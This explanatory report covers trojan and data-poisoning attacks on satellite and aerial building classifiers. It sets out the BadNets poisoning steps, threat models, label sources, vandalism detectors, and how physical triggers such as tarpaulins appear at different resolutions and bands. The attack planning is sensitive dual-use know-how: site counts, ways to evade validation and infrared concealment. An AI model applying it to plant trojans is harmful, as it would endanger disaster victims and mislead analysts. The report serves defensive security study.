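# Poisoned Labels and Physical Trojans in Satellite and Aerial Image Classifiers

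## Overhead image classifiers and how a trojan gets into one

An overhead image classifier is a model that assigns a label, such as "building" or "no building", to a piece of a satellite or aerial photograph. It learns from images that have already been labelled, and an attacker can tamper with those images or their labels to plant a trojan. A trojan, often called a backdoor, is hidden behaviour that appears only when the image contains a trigger, such as a few bright pixels, a coloured square or a real object lying on a roof. The model works normally on other images, so trojans stay dormant during ordinary testing, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme.

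Intelligence agencies and relief organisations depend on these models. In June 2025 the satellite company Maxar announced a contract to supply the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency with machine detections of aircraft, ships, ground vehicles and railcars within hours of each image (Taylor, *AI-powered object detection technology to be provided to NGA by Maxar*, 2025). An analyst who works from a list of these detections has little reason to look for a vehicle that is not on it.

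UNDP's *The Power of Data* (2026), a United Nations account of the Venezuelan earthquakes of 24 June 2026, reports that ground surveys can take weeks or months after a disaster. The first decisions therefore rely on imagery. The dataset page *2026 Venezuela earthquake* describes one pipeline for that event, in which one model finds building outlines on an image from before the disaster and a second model compares the images from before and after. A building that the first model misses has no outline, so it may never get a damage score unless another data source or a volunteer fills the gap. People inside an unscored building may wait longer for a rescue team.

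### From sensor to label to prediction

A satellite scene is usually too large to classify at once, so software cuts it into fixed-size tiles, say 256 pixels on a side. How much ground a tile covers depends on the ground sample distance, which is the width of ground covered by one pixel. At 30 cm, the tile spans about 77 metres, enough for a few houses. At 10 m, it spans about 2.6 kilometres, and a house fills roughly one pixel. Each pixel holds one number for each band, or range of wavelengths, that the sensor records. A colour photograph has three bands, and the European Sentinel-2 satellites record thirteen. A three-band tile of 256 by 256 pixels therefore contains 196,608 numbers.

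Next, an annotator looks at the tile and labels it. From here on, the running example is a classifier that decides whether a tile contains a building, so the annotator records 1 if it does and 0 if it does not.

Real projects sometimes have very few such labels. Microsoft's AI for Good lab runs HASTE, a web platform on which relief analysts label part of a post-disaster scene and get back a damage map of every building. Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues (2026) report in *HASTE* that the platform and its predecessors have been used in more than thirty disaster responses since 2023. In their example from the 2023 Lahaina fire, an analyst had labelled 48 buildings, so one false label would have been 2% of the total. Labelling also starts over with each event. Fortune (2025) reported that after the March 2025 earthquake in Myanmar, the lab had to build a model specific to the city of Mandalay because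 places, disasters and imagery differ too much for one model to work everywhere.

Training produces a model from the labelled tiles. F(x) denotes the probability that the model assigns to "building" when its input is tile x. This probability depends on the model's weights, which are adjustable numbers, possibly millions of them. A loss function measures how far the output is from the label. One common choice is −log F(x) for a tile labelled "building" and −log(1 − F(x)) for a tile labelled "no building". This loss is close to zero when the model confidently predicts the label and large when it confidently predicts the opposite. The training algorithm repeatedly shifts the weights a little in the direction that lowers the average loss over all training tiles. This procedure, called supervised learning, has no step that checks whether the labels are correct.

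The weights stay fixed after training. The model computes F(x) for each new tile, and the user reads any value above 0.5 as "building". Before relying on the model, a careful user measures its accuracy on a validation set, a group of labelled tiles kept out of training.

### Planting the trojan

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, gave the first demonstration of a trojan planted through training images. Carried over to the building classifier, their method has five steps:

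1. The attacker chooses a trigger, for instance a small yellow square, and a target label, here "no building".
2. The attacker copies some of the training tiles that show buildings and pastes the square into each copy.
3. The attacker labels these copies "no building" and adds them to the training set.
4. Someone trains the model in the usual way.
5. Later, the attacker makes the square appear in a tile that the model should get wrong.

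Training produces the trojan because only the square sets the altered tiles apart from clean ones. The altered tiles show ordinary roofs, and many clean tiles with similar roofs are labelled "building". Responding strongly to the square lowers the loss on the altered tiles and barely changes it on clean tiles, so the training algorithm moves towards weights that do this. Gu and colleagues observed that some first-layer filters in a small handwritten-digit network had specialised in the trigger, and that three groups of neurons in a traffic-sign model became active only when the trigger was present.

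The digit network's error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of an honestly trained network, but a single bright pixel in the corner switched its output to the attacker's digit almost every time. The traffic-sign model labelled more than 90% of stop signs with a small sticker as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3% with a yellow-square trigger, against 90.0% for the honestly trained model. With a picture of a bomb as the trigger, clean accuracy on speed-limit signs alone fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, a drop that an average can hide but a class-by-class check would have caught.

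The experiment assumes a powerful attacker, a dishonest contractor who runs the whole training and can change its settings. Gu and colleagues changed them in some of the digit runs to get the training to converge. Their attack is also a dirty-label attack, meaning that the altered images carry false labels. An attacker without access to the labels needs a different method.

### Three measurements on 1,000 tiles

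In this invented example, a relief agency has 1,000 labelled tiles. It trains a classifier on 800 and keeps 200 for testing, 100 with a building and 100 without. An attacker has pasted the yellow square into 40 training tiles that show buildings and changed their labels to "no building".

The poisoned share is the fraction of training images that the attacker has altered or relabelled. Here it is 40 of 800, or 5%. If the attacker had instead added 40 altered copies and kept the originals, as in *BadNets*, it would be 40 of 840, or 4.8%.

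Clean accuracy is accuracy on images without the trigger. On the 200 test tiles, the trojaned model misses 6 buildings and reports 4 that do not exist, so it classifies 190 tiles correctly. A model trained on the same tiles before the tampering misses 5 buildings and also reports 4 that do not exist.

The attack success rate is the share of triggered images to which the model assigns the attacker's chosen label. Suppose a tester knows the trigger and pastes the square into the 100 building tiles of the test set. The trojaned model outputs "no building" for 92 of them. The clean model does so for 5, because it misses those buildings even without the square.

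| Measure | Honest model | Trojaned model |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned share | 0 of 800 (0%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
| Clean accuracy | 191 of 200 (95.5%) | 190 of 200 (95%) |
| Attack success rate | 5 of 100 (5%) | 92 of 100 (92%) |

In a two-class problem, the choice of images for the last row strongly affects the result. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusaqer, 2026) counts only triggered images whose true class is not the target, as the table does. The formula in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers the whole test distribution. If the tester also pasted the square into the 100 empty tiles, the model with no trojan would correctly output "no building" for 96 of them and would score 101 of 200, an attack success rate of 50.5%. A published rate for a two-class classifier means little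 unless the reader knows which images it includes and what a model with no trojan scores on them.

Some trojans respond to the trigger only when it appears on images of one class. Reese and colleagues trained such models by also adding the trigger to images of other classes and keeping those images' true labels. A tester who tries the right trigger on one of those other classes would not find the trojan.

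The agency in the example sees only the clean-accuracy row, where the two models differ by one tile. With 200 test tiles, chance alone moves the score by about 1.5 points in either direction. A larger validation set would not help, because it would only measure clean accuracy more exactly, and clean accuracy does not depend on what the model does with triggered tiles. Two models that agree on every clean tile get the same score even if one outputs "no building" for every building with a yellow square. Gu and colleagues also concluded from their digit experiment that validation testing alone cannot detect the attack, because the validation set holds only clean images.

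A validation set that the agency splits off after the tampering can even mislead. If the attacker had altered 50 of the 1,000 tiles before the split, about 10 would have landed among the test tiles with their false labels, and the trojaned model's matching answers would have been scored as correct. Fresh labels avoid this problem, and HASTE, for example, lets an analyst draw a validation sample from the scene and label it by eye. But if an attacker has put the trigger on three roofs in a city of 20,000 buildings, a random sample of 200 has only about a 3% chance of including any of them. To measure attack success, a tester needs triggered tiles with true labels, which requires knowing or guessing the trigger.

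### Evasion and general poisoning

Evasion attacks are easy to confuse with trojans, but they leave training alone and change only the input to a finished model. *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2022) shows an overhead image of an airplane that a standard network labels "Runway" with high confidence after an attacker has added a faint pattern. Given an image x, the attacker looks for a change δ, smaller than some limit ε, that makes the model's output for x + δ wrong. The usual method computes whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the model's loss, changes the pixels slightly in those directions, trims the total change back to the limit and repeats.

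In evasion, the attacker has to compute the pattern from the finished model or a similar one, whereas an attacker planting a trojan can choose any pattern and train the model to respond to it. Throughout their programme, Reese and colleagues had trouble telling whether a patch that caused strong misclassification was triggering a trojan or was an evasion pattern that happened to work on a clean model. Bad training also produced false alarms. Finding a patch that flips labels therefore does not by itself prove that anyone tampered with the data.

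General poisoning corrupts the training data to make the model worse overall. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call this availability poisoning and note that ordinary performance metrics usually reveal it. Khan and Abusaqer compared it with trojans on small grey images of digits and clothing. They trained three simple types of model on sets of 8,000 images. In each set, they either gave a fraction of the images random wrong labels or stamped a white square in the corner of those images and relabelled them. With 20% of the digit images affected, wrong labels lowered a logistic regression model's accuracy by 7 percentage points, while the trojan lowered it by a quarter of a point and succeeded on 98.8% of triggered images.

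The contrast was weaker for random forests, which average many decision trees. Random wrong labels never lowered their accuracy by more than 0.75 points, so an accuracy check can miss even general poisoning. The images were also tiny and centred, with the trigger always in the same corner. This is about the easiest case for an attacker, so the success rates are weak evidence of how well the attack would work on satellite tiles.

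Vassilev and colleagues point out that trojans are the only attacks in the literature that require the attacker to control both the training data and the data the model receives later. For an overhead classifier, the second requirement can be harder to meet, since an attacker who cannot edit the satellite's images has to put a real object on the ground.

### Whole tiles and single objects

The building classifier gives one label to a whole tile, while an object detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a position and a class. Maxar's vehicle and aircraft products are detections. The traffic-sign model in *BadNets* was also a detector, which first proposed regions of the image and then classified each one. Segmentation models label every pixel. An attacker poisons classification data by flipping an image's single label, but in segmentation, as *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) explains, the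 attacker rewrites the labels of chosen regions.

A detector can fail in more ways than a classifier. Reese and colleagues list triggers that delete a box, add a false one, move one or change its class. Deleting the box around a truck is the closest match to a "no building" output. *Adversarial Machine Learning in the Physical Domain* describes an experiment by Drenkow, Fendley and colleagues (2021) in which a bull's-eye pattern placed with a person made a detector output "teddy bear". The same pattern had no effect when placed with any other object.

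Because of these differences, a success rate measured on a detector cannot stand in for one measured on a classifier. If a tile holds ten cars and the trigger hides one, the attack has succeeded completely on that car, but a classifier that labels tiles by whether they contain any vehicle should still output "yes". Abbasi and colleagues warn that defences do not transfer automatically either, because a detector also has to work out position, scale and context.

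## Stating what the attacker can change: labels, images or objects on the ground

A threat model is a written statement of what an attacker wants, what they can change and what they know. A security test of an overhead-image classifier covers only the attacker described in its threat model. For example, a classifier may withstand someone who falsifies labels and still fail against someone who alters images.

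### Writing a threat model

In a presentation, Vassilev, the NIST taxonomy's lead author, describes attacks along four dimensions: the learning method and stage, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The capabilities include control over the training set, the model or the source code, and query access, meaning the attacker can send the model inputs and see its outputs.

Overhead images and their labels often come from different sources, so someone who can corrupt one may have no access to the other. For example, a satellite company supplies the images, while the labels may come from a volunteer mapper. "Control over the training set" is therefore too broad a term for what an attacker can change.

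For the building classifier, a usable threat model could consist of four statements:

- The attacker wants the model to output "no building" for a few roofs covered with a yellow tarpaulin, and to work normally otherwise.
- They can lay 50 such tarpaulins on open ground before the satellite passes, but cannot edit images, labels or the model.
- They know which city the survey will cover, but not which tiles the agency will choose for training or what type of network it will train.
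- The agency can inspect all its training data and retrain the model, and it has 200 tiles that its own staff labelled.

The statement about the agency belongs there because defences also rest on assumptions. *SCR* (2026) presents a method for detecting poisoned training images. It assumes that the defender controls the training and has a small set of clean, correctly labelled samples, but does not know whether the data is poisoned, how much of it is, what the trigger is or which class the attack targets. A relief agency may not have a clean set. If it takes its reference labels from the same volunteer map as its training labels, one false edit can corrupt both.

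### Five attackers

The table separates attackers by what they can change. All of them also need the trigger to appear in a later image.

| What the attacker can change | What must be true in practice | What this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Images and labels | The attacker prepares the dataset, or can write to the place where the project stores it | A dirty-label attack |
| Images only | The attacker supplies or processes the image files, and someone else provides the labels | A clean-label attack |
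| Labels only | The attacker can edit the map or annotation file, and nobody corrects the edit before the project copies it | A label-only attack |
| Objects on the ground | The attacker can reach sites in the survey area before the sensor does, and the project later chooses those tiles for training | A clean-label attack with a physical trigger |
| The finished model | The user accepts a trained model from the attacker and does not train a new one from scratch | Any trojan, including one written straight into the weights |

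*3S-Attack* (2025) describes two ways an attacker can control training data without interfering with the training itself. The attacker can publish poisoned samples online and wait for someone to collect them, or work as an outside company that collects or labels data. The second route gives the attacker more control over the data the victim receives. A project that buys its overhead images directly from the satellite operator largely avoids exposure to the first route, but one that downloads ready-made tiles from a public repository does not.

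An attacker who supplies a finished model has the most freedom. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) explains that this attacker controls the training as well as the data, or can skip poisoning and edit the weights directly. The dishonest contractor in *BadNets* is an example. The user may never see a poisoned tile, so checking labels doesn't help.

Many projects that do their own training also take on part of this risk. For example, *Eroding Trust In Aerial Imagery* (Lanier, Dhakal and colleagues, 2023) built its Shanghai building classifier on a network already trained on other images. Anyone who does this has to trust both the tiles and the source of the starting weights.

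### Where overhead labels come from

Lanier and colleagues derived their labels from SpaceNet, a public collection of satellite images with building outlines. They labelled each tile by whether it contained an outline listed in the collection's file. Nobody has to look at a tile to label it this way, so an error in the outlines carries over into the labels.

The method also makes some false labels much easier to create than others. An attacker can change a tile from "no building" to "building" by adding one false outline, but has to delete every outline in a tile to make the opposite change. In *SpaceNet*, Van Etten, Lindenbaum and Bacastow (2018) count 302,701 building outlines in 24,586 tiles across Las Vegas, Paris, Shanghai and Khartoum, or about 12 per tile even including the empty ones. An attacker hiding buildings therefore has to make more edits and leaves a larger gap for a reviewer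 to notice.

SpaceNet's outlines would be hard to falsify during labelling. A mapping team at the satellite company DigitalGlobe drew the outlines for the four cities, with one expert labelling each area and a second checking all of it. An attacker would have to get a false outline past the second expert or alter the file afterwards. Van Etten and colleagues still expect some small unintentional errors, especially in rural areas, and did not measure how often annotators disagree.

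Van Etten and colleagues note that the labels of the Massachusetts Roads Dataset, which covers 2,600 square kilometres, came from OpenStreetMap without independent validation. Any registered user can edit OpenStreetMap, a free world map, so anyone who edited Massachusetts roads there before the labels were downloaded could have changed a training label without knowing the dataset existed.

Field apps give a few people a large influence over the labels. In *Deep Learning from Space*, Brewer (2022) trained a model to judge road quality from overhead images of Virginia. In autumn 2020, thirty trained users drove about 2,400 km with an Android app that measured vibration. Because every phone and car vibrates differently, each user also judged the roads by sight and feel, and these judgements set that phone's vibration thresholds between high, middle and low quality. A script then cropped one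 image tile for each stretch of road.

The resulting dataset had 53,686 tiles, an average of about 1,800 per user. By misjudging roads on purpose, one user could have shifted the thresholds and mislabelled many of their own tiles, up to about 3% of the dataset for an average user. The effect on a rare class could have been far greater, because only 712 tiles were labelled "low quality". Users could not change the pixels, but they partly decided which tiles entered the dataset by choosing where to drive. A user could therefore have helped an attacker who had placed objects along a road by driving there. The objects would have had to be in place years before the drive, because the images dated from 2017 to 2019.

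Paid annotators are in a similar position when they work alone. In the HASTE example from Lahaina, one analyst's 48 labels were the whole training set. Having a second annotator label the same tiles independently makes cheating harder, since both would have to give a tile the same false label.

Labels can also come from older land-cover maps, which assign a class such as forest or cropland to each patch of ground. To corrupt these labels, an attacker would have to alter the map file or the data used to make it. Because such maps go out of date, a deliberately false label could be mistaken for an outdated one. When a tile labelled "cropland" shows a housing estate, the most likely explanation is that the houses were built after the map was made.

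### Vandalism on the volunteer map

OpenStreetMap is the label source most open to strangers, and people do falsify it. Examples in *Attention-Based Vandalism Detection in OpenStreetMap* (Tempelmeier and Demidova, 2022) include the deletion of large parts of Munich, an invented town in the ocean and a street name replaced by an advertisement. Players of the game *Pokémon Go* also added false features to gain an advantage.

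Gheyas, Asghar and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Trust in Crowdsourced Data*, describe how the project moderates edits. Software flags edits that break preset rules, volunteers decide whether to correct them, and a Data Working Group settles disputes and blocks persistent offenders. The map also keeps a permanent history of changesets (groups of edits submitted together), which shows who drew an outline and when.

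This policing protects the live map better than it protects a training set, because a project that uses the map for labels usually downloads a copy once. A false edit only has to survive until the download. If a volunteer removes it from the map a week later, it remains in the copy.

In *Henry Marshman blocked by woodpeck*, a block notice from about June 2025 judging by its ticket number, Ramm of the Data Working Group asked a user to explain how they would avoid adding "random buildings" in future. This is the known case closest to the false labels that matter for a building classifier, although nothing in the notice suggests that the user had a classifier in mind. Ramm's *DeFlockerBlocker2026 blocked by woodpeck*, from about August 2026, concerns invented surveillance cameras whose positions spelled out offensive words. In about January 2026 Snijder, also of the Data Working Group, blocked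 an account suspected of links to others that had added fake data with AI-generated images as "proof". Such forged evidence could mislead a volunteer who checks an edit without visiting the place. The newsletter weeklyOSM also reported that the map's operators had temporarily stopped new registrations through the anonymity network Tor after sustained abuse.

Researchers have built detectors to find such edits automatically. Tempelmeier and Demidova trained one called Ovid, which classifies whole changesets. It uses information about the changeset (such as its size and the editing software), the user (such as account age and number of past edits) and each edit. An attention mechanism, which learns how much weight to give each edit, combines the edits into one summary before the network classifies the changeset.

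To collect training and test data, the researchers searched the map's history from 2014 to 2019 for corrections whose comments mentioned vandalism, and traced them to the changesets that had been corrected. They found about 9,000 such changesets and added an equal number chosen at random. They tested Ovid on a held-out part of this collection and on a separate set, half of which was roughly 1,000 vandalism cases that volunteers had identified by hand. Recall is the share of vandalism that a detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged changesets that are vandalism.

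| Test set | Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traced from corrections | Ovid | 80% | 83% |
| Traced from corrections | OSMWatchman | 78% | 71% |
| Identified by hand | Ovid | 70% | 71% |
| Identified by hand | OSMWatchman | 58% | 32% |

OSMWatchman (2020) is an earlier detector for vandalised buildings. The comparison is somewhat unfair to it because the test sets include every kind of vandalism.

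Precision would be much lower in daily use, because vandalism makes up half of each test set but only a small share of changesets on the real map. If that share were 1%, 10,000 changesets would contain 100 cases of vandalism. At the rates from the first test set, Ovid would flag 83 of them along with about 2,000 legitimate changesets, so only one alarm in 25 would be real. Tempelmeier and Demidova also report a stricter setting with 97% precision and 20% recall, which would catch 20 cases here and raise about 60 false alarms.

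Ovid would probably do worse still against someone who wants to poison a training set. Its vandalism examples are all cases that somebody noticed, and Tempelmeier and Demidova assume that vandals don't try to avoid detection. The detector also relies heavily on the user's record. Without it, precision on the first test set fell from 80% to 67%. The researchers argue that faking a record takes a lot of effort because the attacker has to maintain an account for a long time, but that would deter an intelligence service less than a casual vandal.

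Other public data does not fill the gap. Facebook released a collection of vandalised edits in May 2021, but it covers only the names of objects, so it contains no false building outlines (Daylight Map, *OSM Name Vandalism Corpus Released*, 2021). *Vandalism Detection in OpenStreetMap via User Embeddings* (2021) describes a detector that went into regular use on Daylight Map, a Facebook-backed edition of OpenStreetMap data. Ovid appears to be the newest detector with published test results.

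### Documented cases and the SPARTA catalogue

There appears to be no documented case of anyone deliberately poisoning an overhead classifier's training set outside an experiment. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) presents four prominent cases of data poisoning, none involving overhead imagery: Microsoft's Tay chatbot, changes to Wikipedia and the image collection LAION, a Russian-linked network that spreads content into open sources, and a research study on warfarin doses. The lack of cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a working trojan barely changes accuracy on clean images and the attacker has every reason to keep quiet.

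Security planners nevertheless take the threat seriously. The Aerospace Corporation, a US non-profit that advises the government on space programmes, maintains SPARTA, a catalogue of ways to attack spacecraft and their supporting systems. SPARTA's *Modify On-Board Values* (2022, March 2026 version) treats training data as a "control surface", something an attacker can use to steer a system. The entry covers models on board a spacecraft, such as those for detection or data compression, and planning tools on the ground.

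The entry lists several forms of poisoning: hidden triggers in images with true labels, flipped labels, biased selection of samples, and corruption of the calibration or reference data that a project trusts. The poisoned data may enter through science archives, test data, simulated scenes or routine records of the spacecraft's condition. Operators then train a model on it and send the model to the spacecraft as an ordinary update. Later, a simple pattern in an image, a radio signal or the spacecraft's own measurements makes the model misclassify or overlook something, or raise a false alarm, when and where the attacker chooses.

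A companion entry, SPARTA's *On-Board Values Obfuscation* (2022), covers poisoning models used to detect intruders. The catalogue gives this threat higher risk scores than poisoning other models. The scores are notional and neither entry cites an incident, so the entries reflect expert concern and are not evidence of how often such attacks happen.

The original 2022 wording of SPARTA's main entry also claimed that it would not be hard to slip poisoned examples unnoticed into datasets with thousands or millions of entries. The March 2026 text no longer includes this claim. It was plausible for an attacker who can write to the dataset, but it does not apply to one who has to work outdoors. Neither version mentions that someone could poison a training set by placing objects on the ground.

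### Poisoning by placing objects on the ground

Suppose an attacker lays a yellow tarpaulin in an empty field. A satellite photographs the field, and the tile later enters the agency's training set, where an annotator correctly labels it "no building". The training set now contains a tile that links the tarpaulin to "no building", although the attacker has not touched an image file or a label. Later, the attacker lays an identical tarpaulin on a roof and hopes that the model will output "no building" there too.

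Checking labels offers no protection, because a second annotator would agree with the first. The file's history shows no tampering either, since the sensor recorded what was there. Lanier and colleagues simulated this attack by pasting patches into images of places without buildings. The model could label these tiles correctly without using the patch, so true labels make the attack harder to detect but may also weaken it.

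The attacker needs a site well away from any building. If a building stands anywhere in the same tile as the tarpaulin, the true label is "building", and the model learns the opposite of what the attacker wants. The attacker probably does not know where the project will draw the tile borders. If tiles are 200 metres on a side, a tile containing the tarpaulin could extend up to 200 metres from it in any direction. To be safe, the attacker needs a building-free square 400 metres on a side, centred on the tarpaulin. Such a site is hard to find in a city.

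### From poisoned share to sites

Lanier and colleagues trained on 3,650 tiles of Shanghai and tested poisoned shares from 1% to 30%. Raising the share in a simulation only requires changing a setting, but an attacker working on the ground needs an object in the right place for each additional tile.

A 1% share is 36.5 tiles, rounded up to 37, while 10% is 365 tiles and 30% is 1,095. If the attacker knew in advance which places the project would use, they would have to visit the same number of sites.

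An attacker who prepares a site on the ground usually does not know whether it will end up in the training set. SpaceNet's Shanghai image covers 1,000 square kilometres, enough for 25,000 tiles of 200 by 200 metres, and 3,650 of those are training tiles. If the project picks tiles at random, a prepared site has a 14.6% chance of being included, so the attacker must prepare nearly seven sites on average for each poisoned tile.

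Let N be the number of tiles in the area, T the number chosen for training and p the share of training tiles that the attacker wants to poison. If the attacker prepares S sites, each in a different tile, about S × T/N of them will enter the training set. The attacker needs p × T poisoned tiles, and setting the two equal gives S = p × N, which does not depend on T. A small training set is therefore no easier to poison in this way than a large one from the same area, because the attacker needs fewer poisoned tiles but each site is less likely to be chosen.

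| Poisoned share | Poisoned training tiles | Sites if the attacker knows the tiles | Sites if the project picks at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37 | 37 | 250 |
| 10% | 365 | 365 | 2,500 |
| 30% | 1,095 | 1,095 | 7,500 |

The figures for random picking are averages. With 250 sites, the number of poisoned tiles would typically differ by chance from the average by five or six.

If one crew can prepare 20 sites a day, 250 sites (1%) take about two weeks and 7,500 (30%) take just over a year. All the objects have to be in place at once, because SpaceNet covers each of these cities with a single strip of imagery, which for Shanghai dates from 6 June 2015. At 30%, the prepared tiles would cover 300 square kilometres of land without buildings. A well-funded group could manage the 1% case without attracting much notice, but the 30% case would be very hard to keep secret.

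If a project takes tiles of the same places on five different dates, an object left outdoors throughout can appear in five training tiles, so an attacker who knows the places needs only a fifth as many sites. If the project picks places at random and the training set stays the same size, the attacker gains nothing, because the project picks only a fifth as many places and each prepared site is five times less likely to be among them. SpaceNet released its tiles after the satellite had taken the pictures, too late for anyone to plant objects in them. But if a project photographs the same published locations every year, an attacker knows where to go before the next image, and 37 visits would be enough for a 1% share of a training set the size of the Shanghai one.

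## Working out what a trigger looks like from above

A classifier receives an object on the ground as a small block of pixel values. These depend on the object's size and colour, the sensor, the atmosphere, the sunlight and the software that prepares the tile. A tarpaulin that looks bright from the ground may appear in the image as a single dull pixel. A tester who pastes a sharp yellow square into an image file leaves out these effects and may overestimate what an attacker could do with a real object.

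### From metres to pixels

Dividing an object's width by the ground sample distance gives its width in pixels. Trojan research usually gives a trigger's size in pixels, so finding its physical size means multiplying by the ground sample distance instead. At 30 cm per pixel, a white square 25 pixels wide corresponds to an object 7.5 m wide, enough to cover the roof of a small house. In Sentinel-2's 10 m bands, a square 2 pixels wide is 20 m wide on the ground, and a square 10 pixels wide is 100 m wide, larger than a football pitch.

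The table gives the widths of five objects in pixels. The smallest is a 1.19 by 0.84 m car-roof panel that Du, Chen and colleagues tested outdoors in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021). The third column is for a classifier that shrinks a 200 m tile to 224 pixels, a common input size, so each pixel covers 89 cm.

| Object | At 30 cm | 200 m tile shrunk to 224 pixels | At 10 m |
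|---|---|---|---|
| Roof panel, 1.19 m | 4.0 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| Tarpaulin, 6 m | 20 | 6.7 | 0.6 |
| Square, 7.5 m | 25 | 8.4 | 0.8 |
| Square, 20 m | 67 | 22 | 2 |
| Square, 100 m | 333 | 112 | 10 |

Each pixel records an average over the ground it covers, so detail finer than a pixel blends into one colour. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) gives a formula for this loss in printed patterns for vehicle roofs. If a pattern has R cells across its width s, and the ground sample distance is g, each image pixel spans R × g / s cells per side. The paper's pattern had 256 cells across 2 m. At a ground sample distance of 5.6 cm, each pixel averages about 7 by 7 cells. At 30 cm, it would average about 38 by 38, and the whole pattern would be less than 7 pixels wide.

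An object smaller than a pixel changes the pixel's value, but by less than it would if it filled the pixel. A 6 m by 6 m tarpaulin fills at most 36% of a 10 m pixel. If the roof around it reflects 20% of red light and the tarpaulin reflects 60%, the sensor records about 34%. Many ordinary surfaces would give the same value, so the model would have little information to distinguish the tarpaulin from them.

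A 20 m square fills a block of 2 by 2 Sentinel-2 pixels only if its edges line up with the pixel grid. Otherwise, it may fill only one pixel and partly cover the eight around it. To be sure of filling four, an attacker would need a square about 30 m wide with its sides parallel to the grid.

A coarse ground sample distance therefore helps the defender, but it does not rule out a trojan, because a trigger can work while covering very little of the image. The single bright pixel in the *BadNets* digit experiment was one of 784, or 0.13% of the image, and a 6 m tarpaulin covers 0.09% of a 200 m tile. The digit trigger was easier for the classifier to recognise because it always sat in the same dark corner, while the tarpaulin could lie anywhere among roofs, cars and swimming pools.

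### Resizing before the model

Images sometimes reach the model at a lower resolution than the satellite's advertised one. A 200 m tile at 30 cm is 667 pixels wide, and shrinking it to 224 pixels removes about two-thirds of the detail in each direction. The roof panel shrinks from about 4 by 3 pixels to little more than one pixel. This helps the defender, but it also blurs the buildings that the classifier is supposed to find.

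Not all software shrinks its images. For *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) cut large satellite images into pieces of 512 by 512 pixels, which leaves the ground sample distance unchanged. Other software enlarges small tiles. Stretching a 64-pixel Sentinel-2 tile to 224 pixels makes a 2-pixel trigger 7 pixels wide but adds no detail. A tester has to know whether the project shrinks, cuts or enlarges its images before choosing a trigger size.

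*Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing* (Czaja, Fendley and colleagues, 2018) describes a digital experiment in which resizing images seems to have affected whether attacks succeeded. The software scaled every scene to the same number of pixels, so a patch of fixed size on the ground took up fewer pixels in a scene that covered more land. Attacks succeeded more often when the patch had more pixels, and tended to fail on large places such as stadiums and shopping malls. Resizing may not fully explain this difference, because a stadium may also be easier to recognise than an office building.

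### Viewing angle and rotation

An attacker can work out in advance how large a trigger will appear in a satellite image, because the distance between a satellite and the ground hardly varies. A 6 m tarpaulin is about 20 pixels wide in every 30 cm resolution image taken from nearly overhead. By contrast, a sticker on a stop sign has to work at many sizes, because the sign grows from a few pixels to hundreds as a car approaches it.

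Rotation only weakly protects a classifier against a physical trigger. Overhead images have no natural top and bottom, so a patterned trigger on a turning truck or on differently aligned roofs will appear at many angles. But a plain round or square sheet looks much the same at any angle. Developers also often rotate and flip overhead tiles at random during training, since this doesn't change the correct label. If some of those tiles are poisoned, the model also learns to recognize the trigger at every angle.

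The view from above limits where an attacker can place a trigger. A camera directly overhead can't see a poster on a wall, and a tree or the shadow of a nearby building may cover a sheet on the ground. A flat object on the ground also looks shorter when the camera is not directly overhead. At an angle θ from the vertical, its apparent length in the direction of the tilt is cos θ times its true length, or 87% at 30° and 50% at 60°.

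In Shrestha and colleagues' simulations, an evasion pattern on a vehicle roof succeeded 28.9% of the time within 10° of the vertical and never beyond 60°. The failure at wide angles does little to help defenders. Czaja and colleagues point out that images taken far from the vertical are poorly suited to analysis, so an attacker may have no reason to prepare for them.

### Haze, sun and season

Haze scatters light into the sensor and reduces the contrast between a trigger and its surroundings, while thick cloud hides both. Shadows lengthen as the sun gets lower, so a 10 m building casts a shadow about 6 m long when the sun is 60° above the horizon and about 17 m long at 30°. Snow can cover a trigger completely, and a field that was brown in March may be green in June. An attacker cannot control these conditions when the satellite passes, so variation in weather and season should generally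 help the defender.

Standard processing removes part of that advantage. Before distributing its surface-reflectance product for Sentinel-2, the European Space Agency (ESA) estimates how much the atmosphere has changed each pixel and corrects for it. The correction should make the same tarpaulin look more consistent from one date to the next. ESA's *Algorithm Overview* also describes a map of clouds and cloud shadows that comes with the images. A project that uses this map to discard cloudy tiles removes some of the images in which a trigger would have been hard to see.

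The few available measurements suggest that lighting matters less than the trigger's apparent size. When Shrestha and colleagues simulated three times of day, the attack's success rate ranged only from 10.8% to 17.4%. Raising the camera from 19–30 m to 50–63 m cut the rate from 69.1% to 3.6%. They kept the weather clear throughout, so the comparison doesn't cover fog or snow.

### Many bands, and one that hardly shows the ground

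Sentinel-2's thirteen bands differ in pixel size as well as wavelength. According to Disasters Charter's *Sentinel-2*, four bands have 10 m pixels (blue, green, red and one near-infrared band), six have 20 m pixels and three have 60 m pixels. A 20 m square that is well aligned with the pixel grid fills four 10 m pixels, one 20 m pixel or a ninth of a 60 m pixel.

Extra bands make a physical trigger harder to produce, because one material determines the values in all of them. A yellow tarpaulin and yellow paint may match in a photograph but differ in the infrared. Czaja and colleagues note that the attacker can produce only the combinations of values that real materials and their mixtures allow. Someone who edits the image file can set each band separately, and some trojan researchers change only certain bands.

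Extra bands can also hide a trigger from people. Annotators usually look at a red, green and blue picture, so they would not notice an edit confined to the infrared. An attacker could also do this with a physical object, for example by laying green plastic on a lawn. Living grass reflects near-infrared light strongly and many green plastics don't, so the plastic could stand out in the infrared data but look unremarkable in the color picture.

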